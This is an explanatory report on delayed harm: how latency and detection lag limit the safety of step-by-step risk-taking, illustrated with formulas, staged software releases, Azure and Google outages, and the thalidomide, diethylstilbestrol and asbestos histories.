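# Delayed harm and the time between risky steps

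## Why small steps are safe only if harm shows before the next one

Delayed harm is harm that appears some time after the action that caused it. A drug may injure a patient months after the first dose, and a mineral dust may cause cancer decades after a worker breathes it. The delay matters most where people introduce something risky a little at a time. Drug developers raise the dose from one small group of volunteers to the next, manufacturers expand their sales, software companies send an update to a few machines before the rest, and AI developers release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. All of them count on being able to stop if something goes wrong.

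People who take risks in small steps can stop in time only if the harm from one step becomes visible, and someone acts on it, before the next step. A step here means any action that exposes people or the world to a new or larger risk. If the next step comes too soon, people take it before learning whether the last one caused harm, and they may take several more before any harm is visible.

### The parts of the delay

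Latency is the time from exposure to the first observable harm. It was about eight months for thalidomide, a sedative that damaged children in the womb, and decades for asbestos. The detection lag is the time from the first observable harm to recognition of its cause, and the response lag is the time from that recognition to the end of exposure. The feedback lag, *F*, is the sum of all three. The step interval, *d*, is the time between one step and the next.

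An outage at Microsoft shows all of these on the scale of a working day. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that at 09:38 on 29 September 2026 the company began updating an internal service in its Swedish data centres. The update emptied the service's caches, which hold recently used data. Traffic to another service behind it rose to about twenty times the normal level, and at 10:03 customers' requests began to fail. Latency was therefore 25 minutes. Monitoring raised an alert at 10:17, but the engineers then spent hours adding capacity, which did not help. Only at about 15:40 did they change an automatic health check that kept restarting the overloaded machines, which puts the detection lag at roughly five and a half hours. Service recovered 18 minutes later. The feedback lag came to six hours and twenty minutes, most of it spent looking for the cause. (The engineers connected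 the outage with the 09:38 update only at 16:30, when it was already over, so real events do not always respect the order of the definitions.)

### How many steps follow a harmful one

Suppose that today's step is harmful and that nobody slows down until someone has traced the harm and acted. Further steps follow after *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on until *F* has passed, so about *F/d* of them fit in. If each step multiplies exposure by *g*, then by the time of the stop exposure has grown by a factor of

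g^(F/d)

Suppose the feedback lag *F* is 12 months and each step doubles exposure. If steps are two months apart, six more are taken by the time the harm shows, and exposure reaches 64 times its level after the harmful step. If they are twelve months apart, only one more is taken, and exposure doubles. These counts include a step due on the day of the stop, so an interval slightly longer than *F* would allow no further steps.

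| Step interval | Further steps in 12 months | Growth in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 2 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 times |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 times |

Smaller steps help only if the interval between them stays as long as before, because safety depends on how much exposure grows during one feedback lag. Someone uneasy about doubling exposure every two months might instead raise it by 41% every month. But 1.41 is roughly the square root of 2, so two of these steps double exposure, and either schedule multiplies it by about 64 in a year.

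Doctors who test cancer drugs face this problem. They watch each patient for a fixed period for dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects severe enough to count against a higher dose. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial that enrols one patient every 7 days and watches each for 28. When the fifth patient arrives, the outcomes of three earlier patients may still be unknown. The doctors could wait for every outcome before enrolling more patients, but the trial would take much longer. One pancreatic cancer trial that Yin and colleagues reconstructed took 75.4 weeks, and would have taken 162 with the same number of patients and a full wait each time.

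### What silence is worth as evidence

A short wait in which nothing happens feels reassuring. How much reassurance it deserves depends on how the delays are distributed. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution: a harm that is on its way, and has not yet appeared, is equally likely to appear in any coming month. If the mean delay is *m*, the chance that it has appeared by time *t* is

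1 − e^(−t/m)

If a step causes harm that takes a mean of 12 months to appear, there is about a 15% chance of seeing it during a two-month wait. In the other 85% of cases, the harm appears only after the wait is over.

Bayes' rule turns that into an estimate of the remaining risk. Let *p* be the probability of harm before the wait. After a silent wait it is

p·e^(−t/m) / (p·e^(−t/m) + 1 − p)

If *p* was 10%, two months without visible harm lower it only to 8.6%, and a year lowers it to 3.9%. To have a 90% chance of seeing a harm that is coming, a developer has to wait about 28 months (the mean delay multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). If no harm appeared in that time, the estimate would fall to about 1%. A developer who took a step every two months would have taken thirteen more by then.

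Trial statisticians make the same calculation with a different distribution. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BE-BOIN*, a design for dose-finding trials, assume that a toxicity is equally likely to strike at any moment of the watching period, whose length they call *τ*. For a patient who has gone a time *t* without trouble, the chance that it is still coming is

(1 − t/τ)·p / ((1 − t/τ)·p + 1 − p)

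If the chance of harm again starts at 10%, it falls to 7.7% after a quarter of the period passes without trouble, and to 5.3% after half. At the end of the period the formula gives zero, but that result is reliable only if *τ* was chosen well. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 36 trials of targeted cancer drugs in which 57% of the severe toxicities came after the first treatment cycle, when observation commonly ends.

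A single drug can also cause different harms after different delays. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* reports on 576 melanoma patients who received nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack the tumour. The median time to onset was 5.0 weeks for skin damage and 15.1 weeks for kidney damage. A 28-day observation period would have ended before either median, and one long enough to catch most of the skin damage would still have missed much of the kidney damage.

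Chen and colleagues propose a design that requires only part of the full wait between doses. Doctors pause enrollment in the dose escalation while fewer than 51% of patients at the current dose have a known outcome, unless the toxicity already seen calls for a lower dose. They also don't raise the dose until every patient at the current one has completed at least a quarter of the follow-up period. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, with this shorter wait, a patient may fall ill after the doctors have decided to raise the dose.

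### Harm that warns and harm that does not

The exponential example treats harm as a single event with a single delay. When many people face the same risk, a few usually suffer first. If *n* people are going to fall ill, and their delays are independent and exponential with mean *m*, the first case appears after *m/n* on average. With a mean of 12 months and ten such people, that is about five weeks, and a two-month wait has an 81% chance of revealing the danger, up from 15% with a single event. This partial harm hurts the first few people but warns everyone else, and going forward in steps depends on that warning.

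A larger exposed population does not always reveal harm sooner, though. If a disease never appears in the first twenty years after exposure, no one can detect it in that time, whether ten workers were exposed or a million. Early cases may also look like ordinary illness, so the detection lag can be long even when the latency is short.

Terminal harm happens once, to everybody exposed. If operators fill a reservoir a metre at a time and the dam fails, the flood hits the whole town below. Unless seepage or cracking gives an earlier sign, the first observable harm is all of the harm, and there is no time left to detect it or respond. The single-clock arithmetic then applies in full, and for a harm that is coming, the 15% chance of seeing it within two months is also the chance of suffering it in that time. Waiting is still useful if it gives inspectors time to find the weakness in some other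 way, a gain that economists call the option value of waiting.

### Staged software releases

Software companies have set up their work so that most of the harm they cause is partial and appears quickly. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guide to running reliable services, describes the usual method, which is named after the canaries that miners took underground. The birds breathe faster than people, so gas overcame them sooner. In this report's terms, they had a shorter latency than the miners.

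Engineers install the new version on a small part of the service, the canary, and compare it with the rest, the control. If the new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Having a control matters as much as limiting the traffic, because an overall error rate of 1% might look like ordinary noise, but 20% in the canary and almost none in the control is hard to miss. After a full release there is no control, so engineers have to compare this week with last week, and a weekend or a busy afternoon could explain the difference.

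Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, builds waiting periods into its release system. In an article that AWS (2021) submitted to the American standards agency NIST, AWS engineer Clare Liguori explains that some faults take time to appear, so a change released without pauses may reach several regions before the fault shows in the first. So new code typically goes first to "one box" that handles at most 10% of a region's requests, and the system waits at least an hour. After the first region, which has little traffic, it waits at least twelve hours. Later groups of regions are larger, but the waits drop to between two and four hours because the engineers have more evidence by then. A change reaches the whole world in four or five business days. The system can also hold a change until it has been used enough, for instance until at least 100 requests have gone through a particular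 function. If an alarm sounds, the system automatically restores the previous version, often before the engineer on call has started to look, so the response lag is very short.

The practice is now standard advice. Microsoft tells development teams that waiting 24 hours, including a period of peak use, will expose hidden faults in most cases. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the American agencies CISA and the FBI and Australia's ACSC, recommends that a company try new software on its own staff, then on a few customers, then on gradually more, with an emergency stop ready.

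Still, the pace of releases often determines how long a team can watch each one. Google points out that a team releasing daily cannot observe each canary for a week if it runs only one at a time. A team releasing twenty times a day has far less time. More elaborate methods can also miss delayed harm. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that gives a new feature to as many users at each stage as a company's risk limits allow. The company sets the largest total loss it will accept and the probability with which it will risk exceeding that loss. The algorithm uses outcomes from earlier stages, so it leaves out any harm that appears only after its stage has closed, and its guarantee does not cover that harm.

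Some faults get past even careful staging. Performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a release in the quiet hours may look fine until morning. Other faults appear just after the check. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes such a case in the Microsoft network that carries internet traffic to customers' applications. On 29 October 2025 a bad configuration passed the health check at every stage of a rollout and spread worldwide, because the servers crashed in a clean-up task that ran after they had reported success. The rollout had also overwritten the "last known good" copy that engineers keep so they can undo a bad change. Reloading the crashed servers took about four and a half hours.

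Microsoft changed both *F* and *d* in its repair. The servers now finish all their processing before they report, so this kind of fault shows within ten seconds, and a worldwide rollout now takes about 45 minutes instead of five to ten. A related mistake occurred elsewhere in Microsoft's cloud on 30 September 2026. Microsoft found that its system had marked some restarting network gateways as healthy before they had recovered their routing data. The update then moved on to the backup gateways, and some customers lost both.

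A fault can also lie dormant until something triggers it, so waiting alone will not reveal it. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on an example. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to the system that checks customers' usage limits and released it region by region. The faulty code needed a particular kind of policy change to run, and none occurred during the rollout. Two weeks later, on 12 June, someone entered a policy with blank fields. The system copied it around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region at once. The two weeks without a crash had given no information about this fault because the faulty code had not run.

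Rolling back a change also can't undo every harm. Google measures the harm from a bad canary in failed requests, and notes in a footnote that this leaves out incidents such as data leaks. A canary can limit how many people's records leak, but restoring the old version doesn't recover those records, and the people affected remain exposed indefinitely.

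## Thalidomide: harm that took eight months to appear while sales grew

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 under the name Contergan. People took it for sleeplessness and anxiety, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. A dose in early pregnancy could leave a child without arms, legs or ears, or with a damaged heart or kidneys. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug affected over 10,000 children and that companies sold it in 46 countries.

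Most of the damage was obvious at birth, but Grünenthal sold thalidomide for four years because for nearly all of that time nobody connected the damage to the drug.

### From launch to withdrawal

The first child known to have been harmed by thalidomide was born before the drug's launch. Ruthenberg (2016) recounts in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* that a Grünenthal employee gave the drug to his pregnant wife, who had a daughter without ears at Christmas 1956. Nobody suspected the drug. Grünenthal went on to advertise it as non-toxic and sent recommendations to about 50,000 doctors and pharmacists.

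Reports of nerve damage began in 1959. Some patients who had taken thalidomide for months felt painful tingling in their arms and feet that did not always go away. On 14 April 1960 a Grünenthal scientist named Mückter wrote in an internal document that such reports were increasing, and that doctors and pharmacists wanted the drug put on prescription. Mückter opposed this because over-the-counter sales brought in much of the company's revenue. Grünenthal did not decide to apply for prescription status until a year later.

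Also in 1960, the German doctors Kosenow and Pfeiffer described a new type of malformation. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reports that doctors in many places noticed it becoming more common the following year. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, spent months looking for the cause. He and Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of an affected child, talked to as many families as they could find. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, the turning point came when the mother of a girl born without arms mentioned Contergan on 11 November 1961 and the father in another family brought it up the next day.

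Lenz telephoned Mückter on 15 November. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* made the suspicion public on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug the next day. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, had independently reached the same conclusion. In a letter in *The Lancet* on 16 December, he reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with abnormalities of any kind in about 1.5% of all babies.

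### Two weeks of danger and eight months of delay

Thalidomide deforms an embryo only if the mother takes it during a short part of pregnancy. The German researcher Edelgard Nowack identified those days in a 1965 paper, which Newman (2014) translated in *English translations of 3 early German papers*. Nowack started with 945 case records and kept the 82 that gave precise dates for the mother's use of the drug. The drug caused harm when taken between the 34th and the 50th day after the start of the last menstrual period.

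Within those two weeks or so, the damage depended on the day the drug was taken. A dose on day 36 could prevent the ears from forming, and a dose on day 40 could prevent the arms from forming. A dose on day 48 might only add a joint to the thumb. Nowack concluded that the drug attacks the tissue from which an organ is about to grow, a few days before the organ is visible.

Birth normally comes about 280 days after the last period, which leaves 230 to 246 days, or roughly eight months, between the dose and the birth. The mother's own health gave no warning during that time. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, recalled in an account published by the agency that the drug caused defects at doses that had no effect on the mother.

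National figures show the same delay. Canadian companies began selling thalidomide in April 1961, and the wave of affected births there began in December, according to Kennedy (2016), in *Thalidomide*. In Germany, births of affected children fell sharply after July and August 1962, eight to nine months after the withdrawal.

### Why detection took longer than latency

Counted from the first affected child, the feedback lag in West Germany was about five and a half years.

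| Part of the lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Dose in spring 1956 | Birth at Christmas 1956 | About 8 months |
| Detection lag | Birth at Christmas 1956 | Lenz's call, 15 November 1961 | About 59 months |
| Response lag | Lenz's call, 15 November 1961 | Withdrawal, 27 November 1961 | 12 days |

Even counting from the first affected births after the launch, in about June 1958, detection took 41 months, five times the eight-month latency. Starting the count from a single child may be unfair, since one case could hardly have revealed the cause.

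West Germany had no national register of birth defects, so nobody could compare one year's births with the last. Individual doctors saw too few cases to notice a pattern. Lenz and Knapp found that 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg were affected, or about one in 590. An obstetrician who delivered 200 babies a year would have seen about one affected child every three years, and might have attributed it to chance. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* credits "alert practitioners" with detecting the defects promptly. The doctors were alert, but detection was slower than this suggests.

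Other things hid the connection. Many women who took thalidomide had healthy babies, because they had taken it outside the two dangerous weeks. Others miscarried, perhaps before they knew they were pregnant. And when women bought the drug over the counter as a sleeping pill, doctors had no prescription to check.

H. Weicker, who was studying the malformations in Germany, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen an increase too. Only Cincinnati reported any cases, and it was the home of Merrell, the company that was testing thalidomide in America. According to Kelsey, Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on the American market, and reasoned that it could not be the cause if America had so few affected children. The drug was not on sale there, so Weicker had mistaken what was in effect a control group for a population that had received it.

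Grünenthal's conduct added to the delay. Ruthenberg writes that Mückter lied when Lenz telephoned, refusing to admit that he knew of any reports of harm. Vargesson notes that there is still dispute over exactly when the company learned of the danger to unborn children. But it plainly knew about the nerve damage and played it down.

The nerve damage was a warning that did not depend on the births. Adults could report it, and doctors had already linked it to the drug. But about 5 million people took 300 million daily doses between 1957 and 1961, an average of two months' supply each. Many of them probably stopped before the drug damaged their nerves, which made the evidence weaker than it might have been.

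### How exposure grew during the lag

Thalidomide became a large business before anyone recognised the harm it caused. In the winter of 1960 Contergan brought in more than a million marks a month, nearly half of Grünenthal's turnover. The company's staff grew from 420 in 1954 to 900 in 1959 and 1,300 in 1961. Each new market and each rise in sales was a further step, taken before anyone understood the harm from earlier ones.

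According to Kennedy, affected births peaked in 1961, when Germany recorded 1,515 cases, and another 927 followed in 1962. Children born in 1961 had been exposed between about May 1960 and April 1961. If Kennedy's figures count children by year of birth, all 2,442 cases resulted from doses taken after Mückter's document of April 1960. If Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug then because of the nerve damage, it would have prevented these cases even if no one knew that thalidomide harmed the unborn.

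The 927 cases in 1962 also show how much harm can still appear after exposure stops. At the 1961 average of 126 affected births a month, eight months of births would include about 1,000 affected children. Withdrawal came too late to help them. In general, the harm still to appear after exposure stops is roughly the rate at which people were being harmed multiplied by the latency.

Exposure stopped at different times in different countries. The Swedish company Astra sold thalidomide as Neurosedyn and Noxodyn and was reluctant to withdraw it. News reports from Germany used only the name Contergan, so Swedish doctors and patients did not realise that the warning applied to the Swedish brands. In Sweden, a country of about 7.5 million people, more than 100 children had limb defects.

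### Frances Kelsey's delay

Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960, and the next month her supervisors gave her Merrell's application to sell thalidomide, expecting a sleeping pill to be easy to review. By law, an application was approved automatically if the agency raised no objection within sixty days. A reviewer could halt this period by declaring the application incomplete, and Kelsey did so in a letter of 10 November 1960, just as her time ran out, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. When the company sent more material, a new sixty-day period began.

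Kelsey first objected that many of the application's thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Then, in late January or early February 1961, she read a month-old issue of the *British Medical Journal*, apparently delayed by a mail strike. In it was a letter from a doctor named Leslie Florence, who described nerve damage in patients on thalidomide. Kelsey asked Merrell for more evidence of safety, and soon afterwards began to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months.

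Merrell had no good answer, since its only study in pregnancy covered the last months, well after the dangerous period, and it was unwilling to carry out another. Its representative, Joseph Murray, argued that any problem with such a widely used drug would already have appeared. But a lack of reports lowers the estimate of risk only if someone would have noticed the harm and reported it. By September 1961, when Merrell brought its investigators to Washington to argue for approval, about a thousand affected children had been born in Germany since January, as estimated from that year's average rate.

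Murray was also in a hurry. Merrell had hoped to launch the drug by Christmas 1960, when sedatives sold best, and then by Christmas 1961. On 30 November 1961, Murray had to tell the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing it. The review had lasted almost fifteen months. If Merrell had met its first deadline, Americans would have been buying thalidomide for nearly a year by then, and the first affected births would have come in the late summer of 1961.

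A wait of less than eight months would have been too short to reveal the harm. Thalidomide had been on sale in Canada for less time than that when Grünenthal withdrew it, so Canadians could not have learned of the danger from births there in time.

Kelsey didn't foresee malformed limbs, and she said the news from Germany surprised her. Ruthenberg calls this part of the outcome lucky, but waiting makes that kind of luck more likely. Because Kelsey had refused to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety, there was time to learn facts she hadn't thought to ask for.

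The protection was incomplete because Merrell had handed out thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, some of whom had heard that approval was close and that they need not keep careful records. The FDA knew of only thirty or forty of them. Merrell's first warning letter, on 5 December 1961, went to a similarly short list, and the agency did not obtain all the names until April 1962. The company reported that its recall was complete on 20 July, almost eight months after Murray's call. The FDA found about seventeen affected births in the United States, and in about half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey did not claim that the count was complete.

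Better records might have revealed the danger in America first. Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician, gave thalidomide to pregnant patients and delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had the typical malformations, according to Ruthenberg. But the article published under Nulsen's name, which Merrell's medical director had written, described use mainly in late pregnancy. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and new rules required companies to tell the FDA who was testing a drug and to report any alarming side effect at once.

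A harder objection is that Kelsey's delay protected Americans because evidence of the harm came from women elsewhere who were taking thalidomide. If every country had waited, there would have been no affected births to learn from, and the first country to approve the drug would have faced the same danger later.

This is right about what happened, but people can run experiments while they wait. *The History of Thalidomide* states that nobody gave the drug to pregnant animals before people used it, and that researchers demonstrated the damage in rats and rabbits five months after the withdrawal. Kelsey's fifteen months would have been long enough for such experiments, though the results might have been misleading. Mice are less sensitive to thalidomide, and Ruthenberg argues that nobody at the time would have known which animal to choose. Someone therefore has to take a new drug first, and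 the case for waiting is strongest when the first group is small, its members know they are taking a risk, and someone is recording what happens to them, none of which was true for thalidomide's first users.

### Diethylstilbestrol: harm in the next generation

The harm from diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, took far longer to appear. Doctors prescribed it from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. An estimated 2 to 4 million pregnant women took it or a similar hormone, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report on one patient. Their babies usually looked healthy, but about one in 750 exposed daughters later developed clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the vagina.

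*Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*, a review of the disease, reports that a Boston hospital treated seven women aged 15 to 22 for this cancer or a similar one between 1966 and 1969. Vaginal cancer mostly strikes women over 50, so seven young patients at one hospital stood out. In 1971 Herbst and colleagues published a link between the cancers and a drug prescribed to the patients' mothers, and the drug came off the American market for pregnant women that year. Some other countries kept using it into the 1980s.

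About five years passed between the first of those seven patients and the published explanation, much like the detection lag for thalidomide. But the latency was 15 to 22 years, compared with eight months for thalidomide. If doctors had given diethylstilbestrol to a thousand women and then stopped prescribing it for ten years to watch the children, they would have seen no sign of this cancer.

The full extent of the harm took even longer to emerge. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) cites a review of 420 cases, most of them in younger women, with a small second peak at age 42. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compared women born between 1947 and 1971, when doctors were prescribing the drug, with women born earlier, and found higher rates of the cancer in the later-born group.

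### How long safety problems take to emerge after approval

Modern drugs go through much more testing, but many of their risks still become known only after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of drug development, cites Downing and colleagues (2017), who followed the new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later required significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a label. The review also cites an older study, which found that half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

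A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%). Most of these actions added a warning or precaution to the label, but six drugs received new boxed warnings and two left the market for safety reasons.

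The 69% is not directly comparable with Downing's one-third figure, because it includes less serious label changes. Among the 36 drugs, the median time from approval to the first official action was 2.2 years, and a quarter took at least 3.8 years. These times include both the wait for a problem to appear and the time taken to recognise it. The FDA also granted nine of the 36 drugs accelerated approval for additional uses.

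## Asbestos: harm that took decades to appear

Asbestos is the common name for six natural minerals made of fine fibres. They resist heat and chemicals, so manufacturers put them in insulation, textiles, building boards and brake linings. Commercial mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879. Within twenty years industry had developed more than 100 asbestos products, according to *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in a 2001 European Environment Agency study. Taenzer's study, also called *Asbestos*, puts the peak of world sales in 1980. By then doctors had known for fifty years that the dust scarred workers' lungs, and for twenty years that a few months of exposure could cause a fatal cancer.

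### How the fibres cause disease

Cells called macrophages clear dust from the lungs by swallowing it. Asbestos fibres are too long and stiff for them to swallow, and too durable to break down. The review *Damage-Associated Molecular Patterns in Mesothelioma* explains that macrophages repeatedly fail to swallow the fibres, and release reactive forms of oxygen that damage DNA. Some fibres also reach the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. Fluid drains from the pleura through pores about 10 micrometres wide, and *Asbestos and disease genomics* attributes the build-up of long fibres there partly to the size of these pores. The fibres stay in the body, so the injury continues long after exposure ends.

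Asbestosis is a scarring of the lungs that makes breathing difficult and can kill. *Health Effects*, from the American health agency ATSDR, gives its latency as typically 10 to 20 years. *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea* (So, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a mean of more than 45 years in 1,110 cases. The two figures probably describe different patients. The Korean cases were identified from 2009 onwards, so they would leave out workers who breathed heavy dust decades ago and died early.

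Lung cancer appears on average 20 to 25 years after first exposure to asbestos, according to Gee and Greenberg. *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics among Malignant Mesothelioma and Asbestos-Related Lung Cancer Cases in South Korea* reports a longer mean of 40.1 years. As more people smoked, the role of asbestos became harder to see, because doctors had an obvious explanation for cancers that asbestos had helped to cause. In one American study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

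Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, has almost no cause other than asbestos and usually kills within a year of the first symptoms. It typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. The Korean study found a mean of 33.7 years and a standard deviation of 13.8, so about two thirds of the cases fell between 20 and 48 years. *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* followed people who had worked with blue asbestos in Western Australia. The delay before diagnosis ranged from 12 years and 9 months to 58 years, with an average of 35.4 years. That average will rise if more of the survivors fall ill.

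### What doctors knew as exposure grew

In 1930 two British factory inspectors, Merewether and Price, published the first health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 people and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. Nobody employed for less than four years had it, but 66% of those employed for twenty years or more did. The study probably underestimated how common the disease was, because it included only current workers and missed anyone who had left because of illness.

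Evidence of the cancers came later. In 1953 the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths at its factory in Rochdale. Doll found that workers with at least twenty years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and published the result in 1955 although the directors tried to suppress it. In 1960 Wagner and colleagues described 47 cases of mesothelioma from the asbestos-mining districts of South Africa. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children.

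*The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* (Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues, 2005) uses men's deaths from mesothelioma to estimate how asbestos exposure rose and fell. Two versions of the model fitted the deaths equally well; one put peak exposure in 1962 and the other in 1967. Interpolating between the growth rates in each version gives a rough estimate of how far exposure had risen when each piece of evidence appeared.

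| Year | Evidence | Exposure, as a share of its 1960s peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Merewether and Price on asbestosis | About 6% |
| 1955 | Doll on lung cancer | About 60% |
| 1960 | Wagner and colleagues on mesothelioma | 80% to 95% |

Exposure therefore grew about fifteenfold after officials knew that the dust caused serious lung disease. Britain responded to the 1930 study with regulations in 1931 that required dust control and compensation for asbestosis, the first such rules in the world. But they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and Gee and Greenberg report just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

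The rules also did not cover people who used the products, who often breathed more dust than factory workers did. In the United States, Irving Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers and others with at least twenty years' exposure and found asbestosis in 339. Julian Peto, a British epidemiologist, later called it a "stupid mistake" to concentrate on factories.

### When the bans came

Britain adopted a ban on all forms of asbestos in 1998 and put it into effect in 1999, 39 years after the South African study. The European Union agreed a ban in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to apply it. France had banned asbestos in 1997, and Canada, which exported it, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization. Canada lost in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001.

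The United States took longer to ban asbestos. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to phase out most asbestos products. The company Corrosion Proof Fittings and several trade associations challenged it in court. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* reports their argument that the rule would save three lives in thirteen years and cost $128 million to $277 million. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the ban in 1991.

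In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. Chemical manufacturers challenged the rule as too strict, while a trade union, firefighters and public health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (Engelhardt, 2026) because none of the challengers had shown standing, the kind of direct injury that entitles someone to sue. The ban remains in force, though the court did not decide whether the EPA had been right to impose it. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that asbestos already in place remains unregulated.

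### Deaths after exposure fell

Britain has counted mesothelioma deaths since 1968, and statisticians believe the count is complete. Hodgson and colleagues give the totals for 1968 and 2001, and *Mesothelioma in Great Britain in 1968-1983* (Jones, Smith and Thomas, 1988) gives the figures for 1983. The later figures come from *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

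| Year | Mesothelioma deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| 1968 | 153 |
| 1983 | 557 |
| 2001 | 1,848 |
| 2011–2020, yearly average | 2,508 |
| 2024 | 2,146 |

British industry used asbestos most heavily between 1950 and 1980, and exposure peaked in the 1960s. Deaths levelled off in the 2010s, about fifty years later. By 2000 exposure had fallen to around 4% of its peak, but annual deaths kept rising for another decade. The number of deaths in 2000 therefore reflected working conditions in the 1960s rather than the danger from asbestos at the time.

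Mesothelioma accounts for only some of the deaths caused by asbestos. HSE's *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) puts the total at around 5,000 a year, including an estimated 2,000 or more from lung cancer, although nobody can tell which individual lung cancers asbestos caused.

A delay this long lets statisticians forecast deaths decades ahead, because the people who will die have already breathed the dust. Mesothelioma killed 861 men in Britain in 1991, according to Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament. In *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain*, Peto, Matthews and colleagues (1995) predicted that the annual number would rise for at least 15 more years and probably 25. They also gave a low forecast, which assumed that much of the recorded increase came from better diagnosis and that diagnosis had stopped improving. Hodgson and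 colleagues revised the prediction ten years later.

| Forecast | Predicted yearly deaths at the peak | Recorded yearly average, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Peto and colleagues, men | 2,700 to 3,300, about 2020 | 2,091 |
| Peto and colleagues, men, low case | 1,300, about 2010 | 2,091 |
| Hodgson and colleagues, men and women | 1,950 to 2,450, between 2011 and 2015 | 2,508 |

In 1995, Peto and colleagues correctly predicted that deaths would more than double, but the recorded average for men is 23% below the bottom of their main range. They had assumed that the death rate would climb with age in the same way for every generation. In the 1990s, the rate began to climb more slowly for men born later. HSE now finds the highest rates in men born between 1935 and 1939, while the 1995 forecast gave the highest risk to men born between 1943 and 1948.

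The 2005 revision was too low, and its largest error was for women. It predicted at most 276 deaths a year among them, but the recorded average was 417. Many of these women had never handled asbestos at work. An earlier British study could trace only about a third of women's mesotheliomas to a job or to living with an asbestos worker, and HSE suggests that asbestos in ordinary buildings accounts for some of the rest.

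Hodgson and colleagues also expected about 65,000 deaths between 2002 and 2050. HSE's *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) lists 47,281 for 2005 to 2024. Adding the deaths from 2002 to 2004 brings the total to about 53,000. If deaths continue at about 2,000 a year, the total will pass 65,000 around 2030, twenty years before the end of the forecast period.

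### Why waiting would not have been enough

If mine owners had started in 1879 and waited thirty years after each expansion of production to see how it affected people's health, they would have expanded again in 1909, 1939 and 1969. No business could have waited that long between expansions, and competitors would have had every reason not to wait.

Even thirty years would not have been long enough to count the harm. At Wittenoom, doctors reported the first case of mesothelioma in 1960 and the second in 1969, after the asbestos mine had closed. By the end of 2008 there had been 329 cases, of which only 15 (fewer than 5%) appeared within twenty years of the person's first exposure.

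Changing conditions cause another difficulty, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Factories usually became less dusty over time, so evidence of harm reflected dust levels from twenty or more years earlier. Managers could reply that current levels were much lower and presumably safe. Nobody could test that claim for another twenty years, by which time the levels had changed again. A London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry in 1906 that better dust control had made the disease less likely. In 1965 researchers at the Rochdale factory suggested that the special danger to its workers might have disappeared.

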